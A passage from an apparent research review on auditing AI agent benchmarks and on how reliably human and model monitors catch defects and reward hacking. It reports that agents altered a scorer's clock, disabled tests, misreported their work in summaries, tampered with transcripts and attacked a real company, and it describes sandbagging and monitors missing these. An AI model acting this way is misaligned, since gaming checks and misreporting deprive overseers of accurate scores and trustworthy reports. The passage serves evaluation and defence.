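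The study also shows that the measured agreement between two review methods depends heavily on which one is the baseline. For the same GPT-5.5 code, reviewers found 71 known problems both with the question list and with the code alone, another 58 only with the list, and another 28 only with the code alone. Code-only review therefore found 55% of the problems found with the list, while review with the list found 72% of those found by code-only review. In all six combinations, code-only review caught some problems that reviewers with the list missed.

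Luo, Gao and colleagues repeated some of their reviews, which Wang and colleagues did not do. In three runs of one combination, recall ranged from 26.2% to 28.5% with the code alone and from 33.5% to 36.3% with the full trajectory, so the improvement from the full trajectory was larger than the variation between runs. However, this was the combination in which the full trajectory had helped most in the main experiment.

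Two limitations make the overall gain hard to interpret. The code-only reviewer did not receive the task description, which is part of the trajectory, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. A benchmark auditor always has the task description, and so might gain less from a trajectory than these reviewers did. The researchers also did not measure precision, so the trajectories might also have led to more false alarms. Reviews using the question list had a median cost of $1.13 to $2.06, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for reviews of the code alone.

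### Which method finds which defect

None of these studies measured how many defects from the same list could be found using files, probes or runs alone. The table below therefore gives judgments based on the cases and experiments, not measured rates.

Reading files and running probes often work best together. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues, in their tool audit, and Zhang and colleagues, in their grader tests, ran the code to check faults they suspected from reading it.

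Some defects escape all three methods. Buchanan and colleagues tried their system on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. It missed two defects that the collection's maintainers found by hand: a wrong reference answer in a biology benchmark and a question with two plausible answers. Finding such defects can require an expert in the subject. The system also missed a grader whose verdicts varied, which can be detected by grading the same submission several times.

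| Defect | Files | Probes | Runs | Most dependable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, reference solution and grader contradict one another | Usually | Can confirm it | Show how many verdicts it changes | Files |
| Instruction leaves out a choice that the grader requires | Often | Only with a different valid solution | Full programs help more reliably than short summaries | Files |
| Tool does not do what its documentation promises | Often | Yes, if a probe reaches the right state | Only if an agent triggers the fault | Files, then probes |
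| Grader accepts empty or almost-right work | Sometimes | Usually | Only in passing runs | Probes |
| Outside software or data has changed | Rarely | Usually, by rerunning the reference solution | Sometimes | Probes |
| Too little time or memory | Rarely | Often, by rerunning the reference solution | Timeouts and crashes are clues | Probes |
| Verdict varies for the same submission | Sometimes | Usually, by repeated grading | Sometimes | Probes |
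| Grader rejects a valid solution that the author did not foresee | Sometimes | Only if the tester thinks of that solution | Often, if an agent tries that solution | Runs |
| Simulated customer goes off script | No | Rarely | Usually | Runs |
| Leftover files or leaked answers allow a shortcut | Sometimes | Only if the tester knows where to look | Only if an agent uses them | None |
| Answer key is wrong but matches the other files | Only with outside knowledge | No | Sometimes, if strong agents agree on another answer | None |
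| Question has two plausible meanings | Sometimes | No | Sometimes, if agents interpret it differently | None |

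## How often the reviewers are wrong

Auditors make mistakes, whether they are people or language models and whether they read benchmark files or agent runs. Their error rates are hard to measure because every list of known defects is incomplete.

### Why nobody knows the true recall

Studies of benchmark auditing get their lists from four main sources, each with its own gaps.

| Source of the list | What it tends to leave out | Another weakness |
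|---|---|---|
| Repairs by the benchmark's maintainers | Faults that nobody noticed or reported | Some repairs are routine updates |
| Findings that the benchmark's authors confirmed | Whatever the original audit missed | It flatters the audit that produced it |
| Revisions by outside experts | Assumptions that the experts share with the author | Some revisions are unnecessary |
| Faults that researchers planted | Faults that nobody thought of planting | Planted faults may be too obvious, or may have no effect |

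Tu and colleagues call the 12 author-confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench "a confirmed-discovery set, not an independent recall oracle". Confirmation can take a long time. BenchGuard reported 114 likely defects in 45 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, which tests whether models can rebuild programs from scratch. The maintainers have confirmed some but have not published a verdict on the rest, so Tu and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

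At least one of the experts' revisions to BIXBench was arguably unnecessary. A question asked for the difference between two medians, and the experts added that the answer must be a decimal and not a percentage, although the LLM judge already accepted both. Reporting no defect in this question is reasonable, but it lowers an auditor's measured recall.

When researchers plant faults, they know exactly where the faults are. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a model audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to commit sabotage, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would detect concealed sabotage. Similarly, a reviewer's recall on obvious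 defects planted in a benchmark doesn't show how well it would find subtle ones.

Two separate audits of τ-Bench Airline allow a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks both missed. Kirgis and colleagues confirmed faults in 25 tasks, and a team at Amazon AGI flagged 24; 20 tasks were on both lists. The Amazon team found 80% of the tasks on the other list. If it also found 80% of all faulty tasks, there are 24/0.8 = 30 in total, one more than the 29 on the two lists combined. This estimate holds only if every listed task is faulty and the teams missed tasks independently. If some faults are hard for anyone to see, both teams will tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

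### Errors in static reviews

Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the major findings they checked from Auto Benchmark Audit, so someone still has to check the findings of a static review. The auditor's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check. BenchGuard's confidence values, for example, are uncalibrated, so a team would have to check a sample of findings at each confidence level to learn how often they are correct.

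A reviewer can also describe the files correctly but report a harmless flaw. For example, the BIXBench question about medians did omit the number format, but no agent could lose a point because of it.

Human experts make a different kind of error when they share the author's assumptions. The BIXBench experts did not object to the reference solution that drops two samples without saying so, although all five of BenchGuard's models flagged it as a serious problem. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's author had a sound scientific reason for dropping the samples, but an agent has no way to know it.

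### Accuracy on hand-labeled runs

Shao and colleagues audited runs from 15 benchmarks. They used 53 hand-labeled runs from Frontier Science to test how well their detector identified runs in which the agent had copied its solution from the source paper.

| Human label | Detector flagged it | Detector did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source | 29 | 9 |
| Worked out by the agent | 2 | 10 |
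| Recalled from memory, without tools | 0 | 3 |

The detector's precision was 94% (29 of 31) and its recall was 76% (29 of 38). It missed about one in four copied solutions, so the audit may have undercounted them. Shao and colleagues considered the three answers from memory out of scope. These answers may be equally misleading evidence of scientific ability, but a detector cannot trace a source that the agent never opened.

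The precision is high partly because 72% of the runs in the sample contained copying. The detector wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 solutions that agents had worked out themselves, or 17%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 45%. On 1,000 runs from a benchmark where only 5% of agents copied, the same detector would flag about 38 of the 50 copied solutions and 158 of the 950 others, for a precision of 19%.

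On 21 runs from MLS-Bench, the detector matched every human label. Some of these runs were deliberate traps, in which the agent had read a hidden file but not used it. With only 21 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

Accuracy can also vary with the agent under review. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, had a Claude model and a GPT model judge the same runs. The two judges agreed on 97.8% of runs by GPT-5.4 but only 87.2% of runs by Gemini 3 Flash.

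Some audits recheck only the runs they flagged. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), rechecking confirmed all 14 flagged runs by a Sonnet model and all 49 by a GPT model. This is good evidence of precision but gives no estimate of recall.

### The report that AI auditors catch 98% of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the task or the grader instead of doing the work. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported in autumn 2026 that language models catch about 98% of it in agents' logs. That report is based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which reuses runs that METR had labeled a year earlier.

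METR (2025) collected 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 to be benign. The collection has only 103 examples of reward hacking that arose without prompting, which METR found through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification. It also has examples of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. METR created most of these by instructing a model to sandbag and then editing the instruction out of its recorded reasoning.

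METR had several models score each run from 0 to 10. It set the cutoff so that 5% of benign runs would be flagged by mistake, about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that cutoff, the best models caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and kept METR's prompt nearly unchanged. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools reports 98% and 71% to 81%, respectively. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs.

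A newer model does not explain the rise from 87% to 98%, because OpenTools attributes the 98% to GPT-5, which was also METR's best monitor. But with only 103 natural examples, the difference could be only about 11 runs.

Both studies measure recall on cases that people had already found. METR also saw monitors miss blatant cases. In one run, the agent altered the clock the scorer relied on, which made its program look much faster than it was. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

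Label errors can also distort the false-alarm rate. METR presumes another 8,229 runs are benign but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Even a perfect detector would seem to raise false alarms on about 6% of these runs, so METR reports results only on the reviewed runs.

The 98% figure also covers only some of the defects a benchmark auditor needs to find. Reward hacking often exposes a defect in the benchmark, but a detector trained on misconduct may miss a grader that rejects correct work.

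### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 3% of 10,000 runs are affected by reward hacking, and a detector has 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector correctly flags 294 of the 300 affected runs and wrongly flags 485 of the other 9,700, so only 38% of its 779 flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common the problem is:

| Share of runs affected | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
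|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,940 | 350 | 89% |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 3% | 294 | 485 | 38% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. A detector with these rates would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of runs were affected.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising recall. When 3% are affected, raising recall to 100% would add only six real cases, while lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut false alarms from 485 to 97 and make 75% of the flags real. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but usually lowers recall too, so the evaluator has to choose between missing more cases and spending more time reading flags.

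Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough where nearly every case must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common a problem is. The estimate works even when most flags are false. If *q* is the share of runs flagged, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of runs affected is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.0779 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.03, or 3%, which is correct. But the formula needs an accurate value for *f*. If the evaluator assumed a false-alarm rate of 4%, the estimate would be 4.0%, and at 6% it would be 1.9%. A false-alarm rate measured on another benchmark may easily be off by one percentage point.

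### Honest failures and wrong explanations

False alarms are more likely when honest mistakes look like cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests this with a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of orders marked complete. It can raise the score dishonestly by removing difficult orders from the list or marking unfinished ones as complete. A program replays each run, undoes any such step and recalculates the score, so the labels do not depend on anyone's opinion.

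The agent, a small Llama model, produced 14 runs in which it tried to cheat and 35 honest failures. The table compares monitors that received the full record and a computed list of what each action changed.

| Monitor | How the prompt defined cheating | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | By its effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | As the two known tricks | 13 | 20 |
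| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | By its effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | As the two known tricks | 6 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | As the two known tricks | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt mostly traded missed cases for false alarms with the Llama monitor, while the more capable Gemini monitor separated the two groups better. More evidence did not always help. With the "two known tricks" prompt, adding the computed list of changes raised the Llama monitor's false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20 and reduced the cases Gemini caught from 10 to 6.

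Fixed rules did best on tricks that Kezendirane knew about. In a test of an unfamiliar trick, scripted agents raised the score by adding and completing orders that were not part of the assignment. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 30 runs. In the repeat test, the Llama monitor, given the full record, flagged all 25 runs that used the trick and none of 25 similar but honest runs. However, its explanations were wrong about what the agents had done, so someone who relied on them to repair the benchmark would fix the wrong thing.

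These are small models, so the rates do not apply to the strongest current auditors. The comparison still shows why a test of an auditor should include honest failures as well as clean successes. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to investigate other models. With simple rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, and training had to include harmless targets to keep false positives low.

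### Incomplete and misleading records

An auditor cannot reach a sound verdict on a run that has no usable record. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* gives such runs no verdict, and *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, keeps cases with missing evidence marked "unknown" until a person reviews them. Counting unreadable runs as clean would hide the uncertainty. If an audit of 100 runs finds 10 affected and 20 unreadable, the true share of affected runs could be from 10% to 30%, even if the other 80 verdicts are all correct.

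METR's monitors detected reward hacking about as well when the agents' reasoning was hidden, but they detected less sandbagging. METR's explanation is that reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, while an agent that fails on purpose may look merely incompetent. The result for reward hacking is tentative because few of those runs had visible reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) likewise reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

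An agent's visible reasoning may not match what it does. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents for real work. In some, the agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then disabled them. In another, the agent said in its final summary that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not convert. An auditor therefore has to check the tool calls and the resulting files, not just the agent's account of them.

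Agents have also tried to alter their own transcripts, and some succeeded on a small scale, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examined an incident in which agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark attacked the company Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, with a small fraction of the activity missing, and had to delegate much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Their classifiers missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. One estimate of the share of agents that had shown interest in tampering rose from 20% to around 50% under looser criteria that also counted other interference with scoring.

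The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In a benchmark audit, a judge that does this could accept an agent's excuse that the environment was broken or its claim that a shortcut was legitimate.

These errors are more likely in long runs. Kezendirane cites research by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Reviewers can also miss failures by reading each run separately. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, points out that some failures are visible only when an auditor compares several runs.

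### The dispute over after-the-fact monitoring

Wang, Li and colleagues, who built BenchJack, prefer to review a benchmark before any agent runs because they consider monitoring late, costly and unreliable. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Roth and colleagues also consider inspection after the fact unreliable. They propose building known shortcuts into the environment so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used one.

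The evidence supports much of the complaint about reliability. The complaint about timing is weaker, because an evaluator can read runs before publishing a score. The timing complaint is strongest when a run can do harm outside the test, such as attacking a real company, because reading the record afterwards cannot undo the harm.

The main reply is that a review before the runs cannot foresee every path either, as BenchJack's own results illustrate. After BenchJack had exploited each benchmark, a coding agent patched the flaws, and the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. BenchJack then searched again and found exploits that its first review had missed. Only four of the patches had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

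Repeating the cycle worked better on four benchmarks with sounder designs. Three rounds reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though another agent still might.

Planted shortcuts precisely measure whether agents take a known opportunity, but they cannot reveal opportunities the designer did not know about. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that worked out the supposedly random numbers behind a test and so made the best choice in every round. Its code opened no private files, and the auditors found the problem only when they compared what the code did with how the test generated its numbers. In one *BAITBENCH* task, both judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, all based on evidence from the run as a whole rather than on anything directly visible in the code.

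Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change.

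## Combining the two methods in an evaluation pipeline

Static review, probes and trajectory inspection each miss defects that another method can find, so a careful evaluation uses all three. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, so the order below is based on cost and on what each step needs from the one before it. Cheap checks come first so that the faults they find can be fixed before they spoil an expensive agent run or confuse the person reading it.

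### The order of the steps

| Step | Why it comes here | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Static review of every task | It needs no runs and costs less than a dollar per task | A confirmed contradiction makes a task impossible or gives credit for wrong work |
| 2. Probes of the tools, grader, network and reset | They confirm static findings and show that the harness works | The reference solution fails, an empty submission passes, a verdict varies, or the agent can reach something it should not |
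| 3. Pilot with several different agents, whose runs people and models read | Agents try solutions and shortcuts that the author did not foresee | The records do not show why runs passed or failed |
| 4. Repair | Fixing a fault now avoids paying for the full evaluation twice | Honest solutions no longer pass, or a fresh run still triggers the fault |
| 5. Full evaluation | The cheaper checks have removed the faults they can find | Many runs crash, time out or leave incomplete records |
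| 6. Inspection of sampled passes and fails | Rare faults appear only among many runs | Confirmed faults could change the main result |
| 7. Rescoring | It needs the list of confirmed faults | The ranking depends on how the team treats disputed tasks, and the report does not say so |
| 8. Fresh audit for a stronger model or new scaffold | New agents find new solutions and shortcuts | Nobody has read the new agent's passing runs |

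These conditions block release of the benchmark in the first four steps and release of the scores in the last four. They are judgments rather than an accepted standard, and a team should write down its own version before the pilot, because people find it easier to dismiss a fault once they know whose score it lowers.

The probes should include some attempts to cheat. Wang, Li and colleagues, who built BenchJack, end their checklist with "adversarial smoke tests", which are quick attempts to score well without doing the task. The pilot should use agents that differ in both model and scaffold, since several versions of one model may all solve a task the same way.

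If a repair blocks a shortcut and no agent then passes honestly, Luo and colleagues report the task as sealed but not yet validated for reuse. The task may just be hard, but no agent has shown that it can still be solved.

It is better to inspect agent runs before publishing results, because a team that has already announced a ranking has a reason to defend it. Dubois and colleagues read their Cybench runs for quality control before they interpreted the scores.

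A benchmark needs a new audit when a stronger model is tested, because the model may exploit tasks that earlier models solved legitimately, as happened on SWE-bench Pro. New evaluation software can also expose old defects. Luo and colleagues cite an effort to move command-line tasks from Agents' Last Exam to a new framework. Some defects became visible only when people deployed the tasks, reran them and inspected the records.

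A new audit can reuse much of the earlier work. The team reruns its saved probes, reviews any files that have changed, and spends most of its effort on the new agent's passing runs.

### Passing findings from one method to the other

After static review finds a defect, the people reading runs can check whether any agent reached it and whether it changed a verdict, which determines how urgent the repair is. For example, the commented-out check in tau2-bench lets an agent add data to a suspended phone line. A program can search every recorded run for that call and check whether the line was suspended at the time. If it finds a case, the team can repair the tool and rerun the task to see whether the verdict changes.

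| What the runs show | What to do with the task | What to do with published scores |
|---|---|---|
| No run reached the defect | Repair it in the next version | Keep them |
| Runs reached it, but correcting it changes no verdict | Repair it in the next version | Keep them and disclose the fault |
| It changed verdicts | Repair or exclude it now | Correct them |

If no run reached the defect, that finding holds only for the agents in those runs, so evaluators have to repeat the search for each new agent.

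Findings from runs can also become new tests or rules. A person reading one run may discover a fault that affects dozens of tasks, and a program can then check the other tasks for it.

| Finding in a run | New check | Where else to use it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE accepts compressed data that nobody can decompress | A test that restores the original data | Other tasks that reward a smaller or faster result |
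| Terminal-Bench 2 rejects a valid build made with `cmake` | A `cmake` build that the grader must accept | Tasks whose tests assume one build tool |
| SWE-bench agents read later commits | A probe that searches the environment for the fix | Every task that uses the same build script |
| A search engine blocks an AssistantBench agent | A test search before each evaluation | Every task that relies on that search engine |

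The *TestJack* experiments showed that this exchange can greatly improve a benchmark's tests. However, a test written in response to one agent's mistake may reject another agent's reasonable choice. Each new test should go through the same probes as the original grader, including valid alternative solutions.

### One leak from discovery to repair

The SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent copied the fix from git history illustrates the whole process. The agent has to add a function to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The function finds the best available language and formatting settings. Luo and colleagues found the leak in a passing run by Claude Opus 4.7, which had searched the project's history for the file it was supposed to write.

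Earlier steps could have caught this leak. A static reviewer who knew that the environment contained the project's history could have asked whether the fix was in it. A probe could then have found the fix without running an agent, because it was still accessible in the environment, which held 692 named references to saved versions of the project. The run also showed that an agent would look for the fix and use it, but the run alone could not show whether the leak had changed the verdict, because the model might have solved the task anyway.

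Two repairs, one written by people and the other by an automated system, removed the later history from the agent's environment. Luo and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging such a repair. "Route closure" means that replaying the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected material. In this case the replay failed because the commit was gone. "Empirical channel closure" means that no fresh run reaches the material by any route. This standard is stricter, but it covers only the agents tested and the number of attempts they made.

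In fresh runs, Claude Opus 4.7 passed both repaired versions with code that the judges considered legitimate, so it could do the task without the leak. Its original pass was poor evidence of that ability, but counting it as a failure would have understated what the model could do.

A team would then turn this finding into a probe and run it on every task in the benchmark. The probe should look for the protected content, not just the route that one agent took. In another task that Luo and colleagues repaired, the replay failed as intended, but a second copy of the hidden test was still readable.

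### Repairing exploitable graders in rounds

BenchJack can also guide repairs. A coding agent patches the benchmark after each attack until BenchJack can no longer build a working exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the cycle on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of exploitable tasks started near 100% on most of them and below 90% on AgentBench, and three rounds cut it to under 10% on all four. The researchers chose these four because they had held up best after a single round of repairs, so the result does not apply to all ten benchmarks in the study.

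The benchmarks that stayed secure after repair had strong isolation between agent and grader, scoring rules that always give the same result, and output in a fixed format that a program can read reliably. Some of the others run the agent and the grader in the same process. Patching individual exploits in those benchmarks helps little, because the agent can still interfere with the grader in other ways. They need to be redesigned to separate the two.

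Another problem is that the cycle's stopping rule requires only that BenchJack fail, so a grader that rejected every submission would satisfy it. After each round, an evaluator should therefore check that the grader accepts the reference solution and several valid alternatives. In the "hacker-fixer" loop, which Luo and colleagues cite, a separate solver confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, this loop reduced the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero.

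### Estimating how many defects both audits missed

A team deciding whether to release a benchmark also needs to estimate how many defects remain. It can do this from the overlap between two separate audits, as with τ-Bench Airline.

The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. The share of marked animals in the second sample indicates how much of the population the first sample covered. In software inspection, each inspector's list of defects serves as one sample. Software researchers adopted the method in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

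Suppose static review finds 40 confirmed defects, trajectory inspection finds 50, and 27 are on both lists. Together, the audits have found 40 + 50 − 27 = 63 different defects. Trajectory inspection found 27 of the 40 defects on the static list, or 67.5%. If it also found 67.5% of all defects, the total is 50 / 0.675, which is the same as

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 50 / 27 ≈ 74

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each audit and *m* is the number found by both. About 11 defects would then remain undiscovered.

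The estimate requires both audits to examine the same version of the benchmark, which is easy to arrange. It also assumes that a given audit is equally likely to find every defect, but this is rarely true. Both methods tend to find a test that requires an unstated file path, because the requirement is visible in the files and makes nearly every run fail, whereas both may miss a subtle error in an answer key.

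Suppose a benchmark has 100 defects, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each audit independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each audit finds 40 + 10 = 50 defects, and 34 of these are found by both audits (32 easy and 2 hard). The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74, well below the true 100. The estimate is too low because the formula treats all defects as equally easy to find, while the overlap comes almost entirely from the easy ones.

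The estimate can also be too high. If static review finds mainly faulty tools and trajectory inspection finds mainly problems with live websites, the two lists will overlap less than chance would predict. Failing to recognize that two findings describe the same defect also raises the estimate. With 24 matches instead of 27, the estimate in the first example rises from 74 to 83. People should therefore remove false alarms and match the remaining findings by root cause before using the formula.

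In software inspections, capture-recapture more often underestimates the number of defects than overestimates it. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to the method's assumptions, which software development does not completely satisfy. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents and found that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend the "jackknife" estimator, which allows for some defects being easier to find than others. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations in the field also recommend it.

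The simplest jackknife estimate is the number of known defects plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one of *k* audits found. In the first example, 36 defects appear on only one list, so the estimate is 63 + 36/2 = 81. In the example with 100 real defects, the estimate is 82, which is closer than 74 but still too low.

With only two audits, a team should treat the figure of 11 missing defects as a warning rather than a measurement. The team could get four lists of defects by having two unrelated models each perform both kinds of audit, although the models may share some blind spots. No version of the method can account for defects that none of the audits could have found.

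The estimate still helps a team interpret small differences in scores. If each of the 11 missing defects affects a different task in a 500-task benchmark, they affect 2.2% of the tasks. A one-point lead would then be weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

### Repair, exclusion or retirement

Repairing a task is usually the best response to a confirmed defect if the task's purpose is clear and the fix does not change what it measures. Excluding the task makes more sense when experts cannot agree on the right answer, an essential website has disappeared, or there is no time to test a repair. Exclusion is quick, but it can leave a benchmark with too few tasks of one kind. Retiring the whole benchmark is appropriate when faults or leaked answers affect so many tasks that the remaining differences between agents' scores mean little, as OpenAI concluded about SWE-bench Verified.

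Any change that could alter a verdict should get a new version number, including changes to the tools, time limits and harness as well as the instructions and tests. Scores from different versions should not appear in the same ranking, because a newer agent could gain several points from the repairs alone.

Older agents then need new scores, which means running them again unless the fault affected only grading. Suppose a team repairs 40 of 500 tasks, its leaderboard has ten agents, and running one agent on one task costs $2. Rerunning every agent once would cost $800 for the repaired tasks or $10,000 for the whole benchmark. Combining the new results with the old ones is fair only if the harness and the other 460 tasks have not changed.

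If some old models are no longer available, the team can leave their scores with the old version or compare all the agents on only the 460 unchanged tasks.

Other evaluators also need to know about the defect. Kirgis and colleagues note that such findings are scattered across papers, blog posts and social media. They recommend keeping a public registry of known problems for each benchmark and releasing run records, with restricted access where necessary.

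### What exclusion does to a leaderboard

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing every task in which the trajectory mode of Auto Benchmark Audit had reported a major or minor issue. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (both figures appear to be percentage points). On DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, the average gain was about 12.8 points.

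The table shows five entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with their ranks in parentheses.

| Agent | Original score | Without any flagged tasks | Without tasks with major issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1) | 90.8% (1) | 84.1% (1) |
| EPAM AI/Run Developer Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5) | 87.5% (13) | 81.3% (7) |
| ACoder | 76.4% (8) | 87.5% (14) | 81.7% (6) |
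| Warp | 75.6% (11) | 88.3% (4) | 79.7% (15) |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% (15) | 88.0% (7) | 80.0% (14) |

The leader stays the same, but the middle of the ranking depends on which tasks are removed. Warp rises seven places under the broader rule and falls four under the stricter one, while ACoder moves in the opposite direction both times. Many of the score differences are small. Under the broader rule, fourth and fifteenth place are only 0.8 points apart, or about three tasks.

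On Terminal-Bench 2, Codex with GPT-5.5 stayed in first place whether Wang and colleagues removed all flagged tasks or only those with major issues. Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex rose from seventh to second under the first rule and to fifth under the second. ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from fifth to twelfth under the first rule and to seventh under the second.

An agent's gain from exclusion depends only on how many tasks the team removes and how often the agent had passed them, not on whether those tasks were defective. Suppose an agent passes a share *p* of a benchmark's *N* tasks and a share *q* of the *k* tasks that the team removes. Its score changes by

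*k*(*p* − *q*) / (*N* − *k*)

For example, suppose an agent passes 75% of 500 tasks, including 25 of the 100 that an auditor flags. Removing the flagged tasks raises its score to 350/400, or 87.5%. Suppose people then check the flags and find that 30 of those tasks are sound. If the agent passed about a quarter of the 30, restoring them lowers its score to about 83.1%, so the wrong flags had inflated it by more than four points.

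Wang and colleagues' more conservative results are better supported. Reviewers confirmed nearly all the major trajectory findings they checked on SWE-bench Verified, and removing only tasks with major issues raised the top 15 agents' scores by 4.1 to 5.3 points. The larger increase also depends on minor findings, which reviewers confirmed less often than major ones when checking the static mode.

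A team should exclude only tasks whose defects people have confirmed, exclude the same tasks for every agent, and set the exclusion rule before seeing how it affects the ranking. Ideally, the people confirming the defects would not know which company's agent passed or failed. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted scores alongside the original ones, so readers can judge how much the exclusions change the scores.

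### A budget for 500 tasks

Based on published costs, static review of 500 tasks would cost about $300 with Auto Benchmark Audit, at about $0.60 per task. BenchGuard would cost less. Tu and colleagues spent $14.38 to audit 50 tasks with it using five models, so 500 tasks would cost about $144, or about $60 with Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

The cost of reading a run depends heavily on its length. The budget below assumes $1.50 to read each run, in line with the cost of the trajectory-based code reviews in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. It also assumes $2 to execute each agent run, $0.05 to grade each submission, and $60 per hour for human work.

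| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Static review | 500 tasks at $0.60 | $300 |
| People check major static findings | 130 findings, 10 minutes each | $1,300 |
| Probes of the graders | 5 gradings for each of 500 tasks | $125 |
| Pilot runs | 100 tasks with 3 agents | $600 |
| A model reads the pilot runs | 300 runs at $1.50 | $450 |
| A model reads runs from the full evaluation | 1,000 runs at $1.50 | $1,500 |
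| People check findings from runs | 150 runs, 15 minutes each | $2,250 |
| Total | | $6,525 |

The estimate of 130 static findings is based on 20% of tasks having a major issue, with 1.3 findings per affected task. These are roughly the rates that Wang and colleagues found in agentic benchmarks. The budget excludes repairs, writing special probes for tools, and the full evaluation. The full evaluation would cost another $5,000 for five agents at $2 per run.

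People's time accounts for more than half of the total, while static review accounts for less than 5%. But the cost of reading runs could be much higher. At about $9 per run, as in the full *TestJack* audit, reading the same 1,300 runs would cost $11,700 and raise the total to $16,275.

When money is short, the first thing to cut is the number of runs read from the full evaluation. The 1,000 runs in the budget allow for one pass and one fail per task. A sample of 300 could combine 125 random runs with 175 that look suspicious, such as very short passes and failures by strong agents. The random runs alone give about a 95% chance of finding a defect that shows up in 3% of runs, if the judge recognizes 80% of cases. Reading 300 runs instead of 1,000, and having people check 75 instead of 150, lowers the total cost to $4,350. The main risk is missing defects confined to a single task.

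Next, the team can run the pilot on fewer tasks but keep the same variety of agents. It should still read both successful and failed runs. If it read only failed runs to save money, it would fix the faults that lower scores and leave those that raise them in place.

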